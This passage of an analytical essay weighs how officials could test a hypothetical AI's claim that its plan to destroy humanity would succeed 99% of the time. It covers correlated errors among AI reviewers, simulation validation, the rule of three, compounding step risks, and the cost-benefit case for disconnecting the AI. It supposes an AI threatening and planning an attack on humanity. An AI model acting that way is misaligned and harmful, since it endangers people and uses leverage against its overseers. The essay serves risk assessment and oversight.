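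Corrections can carry over to new kinds of work. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple program to estimate an agent's chance of success from the record of its work. The program was better calibrated than the methods they compared it with on a set of tasks it had not been trained on. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also reports improvements on unfamiliar questions, though these were factual questions whose answers an agent could look up.

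A correction that works for most AIs can still fail badly for one of them. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a program that predicts from the first part of an agent's work whether it will succeed, using agents that were not in the program's training data. The program's errors typically differed by 2 to 4 percentage points from one agent to the next. But its predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were off by about 14 points, and its predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were off by about 11. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training data and the tasks, although Cao did not confirm them on a second set of tasks. These agents were all doing the same kind of programming work, whereas a correction learned from harmless projects would have to remain accurate when applied to a war.

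### Second opinions

Other AIs could review the plan, but they may make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

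Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. If two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims, that drop would reduce the share of false claims they both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%. So choosing more accurate reviewers can help more than choosing reviewers from different families.

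However, more accurate models may be less independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make more similar mistakes. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. Choosing groups of models for their differences brings some benefit. Such groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), but on the test with the largest improvement they also left more questions unanswered.

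A different kind of argument can add more evidence than another model. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider that gave three reasons why tiny black holes would not destroy the Earth. Physicists expected such black holes to decay at once. Any that didn't decay should be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make collisions in nature a good guide to the danger. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The analysis would mislead only if all three arguments failed.

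People who run power networks or have managed real emergencies could examine the steps of the AI's plan that they know about, using experience that isn't in the AI's training data. Ord and colleagues also recommend splitting the assessors into two teams. One team tries to reach a fair estimate while the other argues that the danger is real, and then they criticise each other's work.

### Checking the simulation as engineers would

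Engineers separate three tasks when they decide whether to trust simulations of bridges, aircraft and reactors. In verification, they check whether the program correctly carries out the calculations its designers intended. In validation, they compare the results with the real world. In uncertainty quantification, they estimate how much the answer could vary, given everything they don't know.

Someone else could check the AI's simulation by rerunning it from the same code and random seeds, and by trying it on simple cases with known answers. A simulation that passes these tests could still contain errors. Ord and colleagues mention a widely used search program that worked for nine years before anyone found that it failed on very long lists.

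*Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, describes validation as checking that reality lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction. The tolerance depends on what the model is for. An AI that would attack only if it had a 99% chance of success needs an estimate accurate to within about a percentage point. An official deciding whether to disconnect the AI may only need to know whether the chance is above a few percent, and a much cruder model could be enough for that.

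Nobody can check the prediction that humanity would die, but a world model that can simulate a global war should also be able to predict smaller events that people can check, such as how quickly companies notice break-ins or how a city copes with a long power cut. If it gets these wrong, its larger predictions deserve little trust, though getting them right wouldn't be enough to prove the larger ones.

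The 99% also needs an uncertainty range that reflects more than the number of rollouts. The National Research Council notes that simulation results almost always depend on uncertain inputs and on approximations that introduce errors. Assessors could rerun the simulation, changing one assumption at a time. If the plan succeeds 99% of the time when governments quarrel and 40% of the time when they cooperate, and both seem equally likely, its overall chance of success is about 70%. Assessors would also learn which assumption to investigate next.

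### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose the AI attempts *n* harmless tasks and succeeds at all of them. If its real failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A perfect record therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect.

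| Successes without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

The 1,250 comes from *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller. The researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, they could be 95% confident that the real rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. This is an upper limit, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that treating it as the actual rate can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is.

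*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers of a trial that found no harmful events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to the AI's record. If testers would notice only half of its failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If 300 tasks were so alike that they amounted to only 30 independent tests, the limit would be 10% instead of 1%.

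The rule also applies to false claims. Suppose testers question 100 independent AIs that cannot do some harmless task, and none of them claims a 99% chance of success. The rate of false claims could still be 3%. An official who started at 2% could then justify a probability of at least 38%, provided AIs are no more likely to make false claims about destroying humanity than about the harmless task. To justify 65%, the testers would need about 300 such AIs with no false claims, and that many independent AIs may not exist.

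### When every part passes

Suppose each of the plan's 20 steps has a harmless equivalent, and the AI performs each equivalent 300 times without failing. Every step could still fail 1% of the time, which would give the whole plan an 82% chance of succeeding. But this calculation assumes that each step works as well during the attack as its equivalent did when tested alone.

The tests can't show how one step changes the next. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and testers who try each step alone correctly find a 1% chance that people will notice and stop it. They would expect the whole plan to have about an 82% chance of success (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times). But if people become more alert during the attack, so that the chance of stopping it rises from 1% at the first step to 2% at the second and 20% at the last, the plan's chance of success is 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.80, or about 10%.

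Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. The two pieces of software in the Mars Climate Orbiter case could each have passed a test in its own units. Two steps of a plan may need the same computers at the same time, or a delay in one may ruin the timing of the other. Engineers test the assembled machine to catch such failures, but nobody could test the assembled plan without attacking humanity.

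If the AI passes every test, the official should still raise their estimate, because an AI that couldn't carry out the plan would probably have failed some of them.

### Deciding what to do

After all these checks, the official may still be unsure whether the chance is 6% or 65%, but that doubt doesn't make the risk safe to ignore. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticises the argument that since nobody can predict how AI will turn out, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't make the ship safe. Another essay, *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, points out that a company should be alarmed to hear that its security engineers don't understand the system they protect.

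A precaution is worthwhile if the expected loss that it prevents is greater than its cost. Let *q* be the chance that the AI destroys humanity, which combines the chance of an attempt with the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the loss is *L*, and a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk, it pays when

*q* > *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose losing humanity is only 100 times as bad as the cost of keeping the AI disconnected for a year, and disconnecting it halves the risk. In units of that cost, the results are:

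| Chance that the AI destroys humanity | Expected loss if nobody acts | Expected loss plus cost if people disconnect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 3% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |

Disconnecting the AI for a year is worthwhile if the chance that it will destroy humanity is above 2%. If the AI is 10% likely to make an attempt and the attempt would succeed 33% of the time, that chance is 3.3%, and the official should disconnect it. Using the AI's own 99% estimate of success would raise the chance to 9.9% but lead to the same decision, so the official doesn't need to settle which figure is correct. If the chance of success were 6%, the overall chance would be 0.6%, which is too low to justify the cost of a year's disconnection. A precaution that halved that risk for a tenth of the cost would still be worthwhile.

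The ratio of 100 is deliberately low. With about 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Few precautions against a single AI would do anywhere near a hundredth of that harm. But giving in to the AI's demands would encourage other AIs to bluff, and threatening it could provoke an attack. Limiting its access while the tests continue doesn't reward the claim, and people can restore access if the claim proves false.

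The main objection to this reasoning is that it seems able to justify anything. If the possible loss is large enough, even a one in a trillion chance of it can outweigh any sacrifice, so anybody could get what they wanted by inventing a big enough threat. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues consider the similar worry that nobody can be certain dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

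*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that the probabilities used in managing risks are often rough and disputed. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned against the launch without any large trials to support them. Waiting for precise figures would have been a choice then, as it would be with the AI.

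That reply works only if some evidence supports a probability of a few percent. The official's initial 2% was invented for the example, and multiplying it by 8 billion deaths doesn't make it better founded. An official who found that almost every AI makes this claim, whether or not it could destroy humanity, would learn nothing from hearing it and would need other evidence to justify an expensive precaution.
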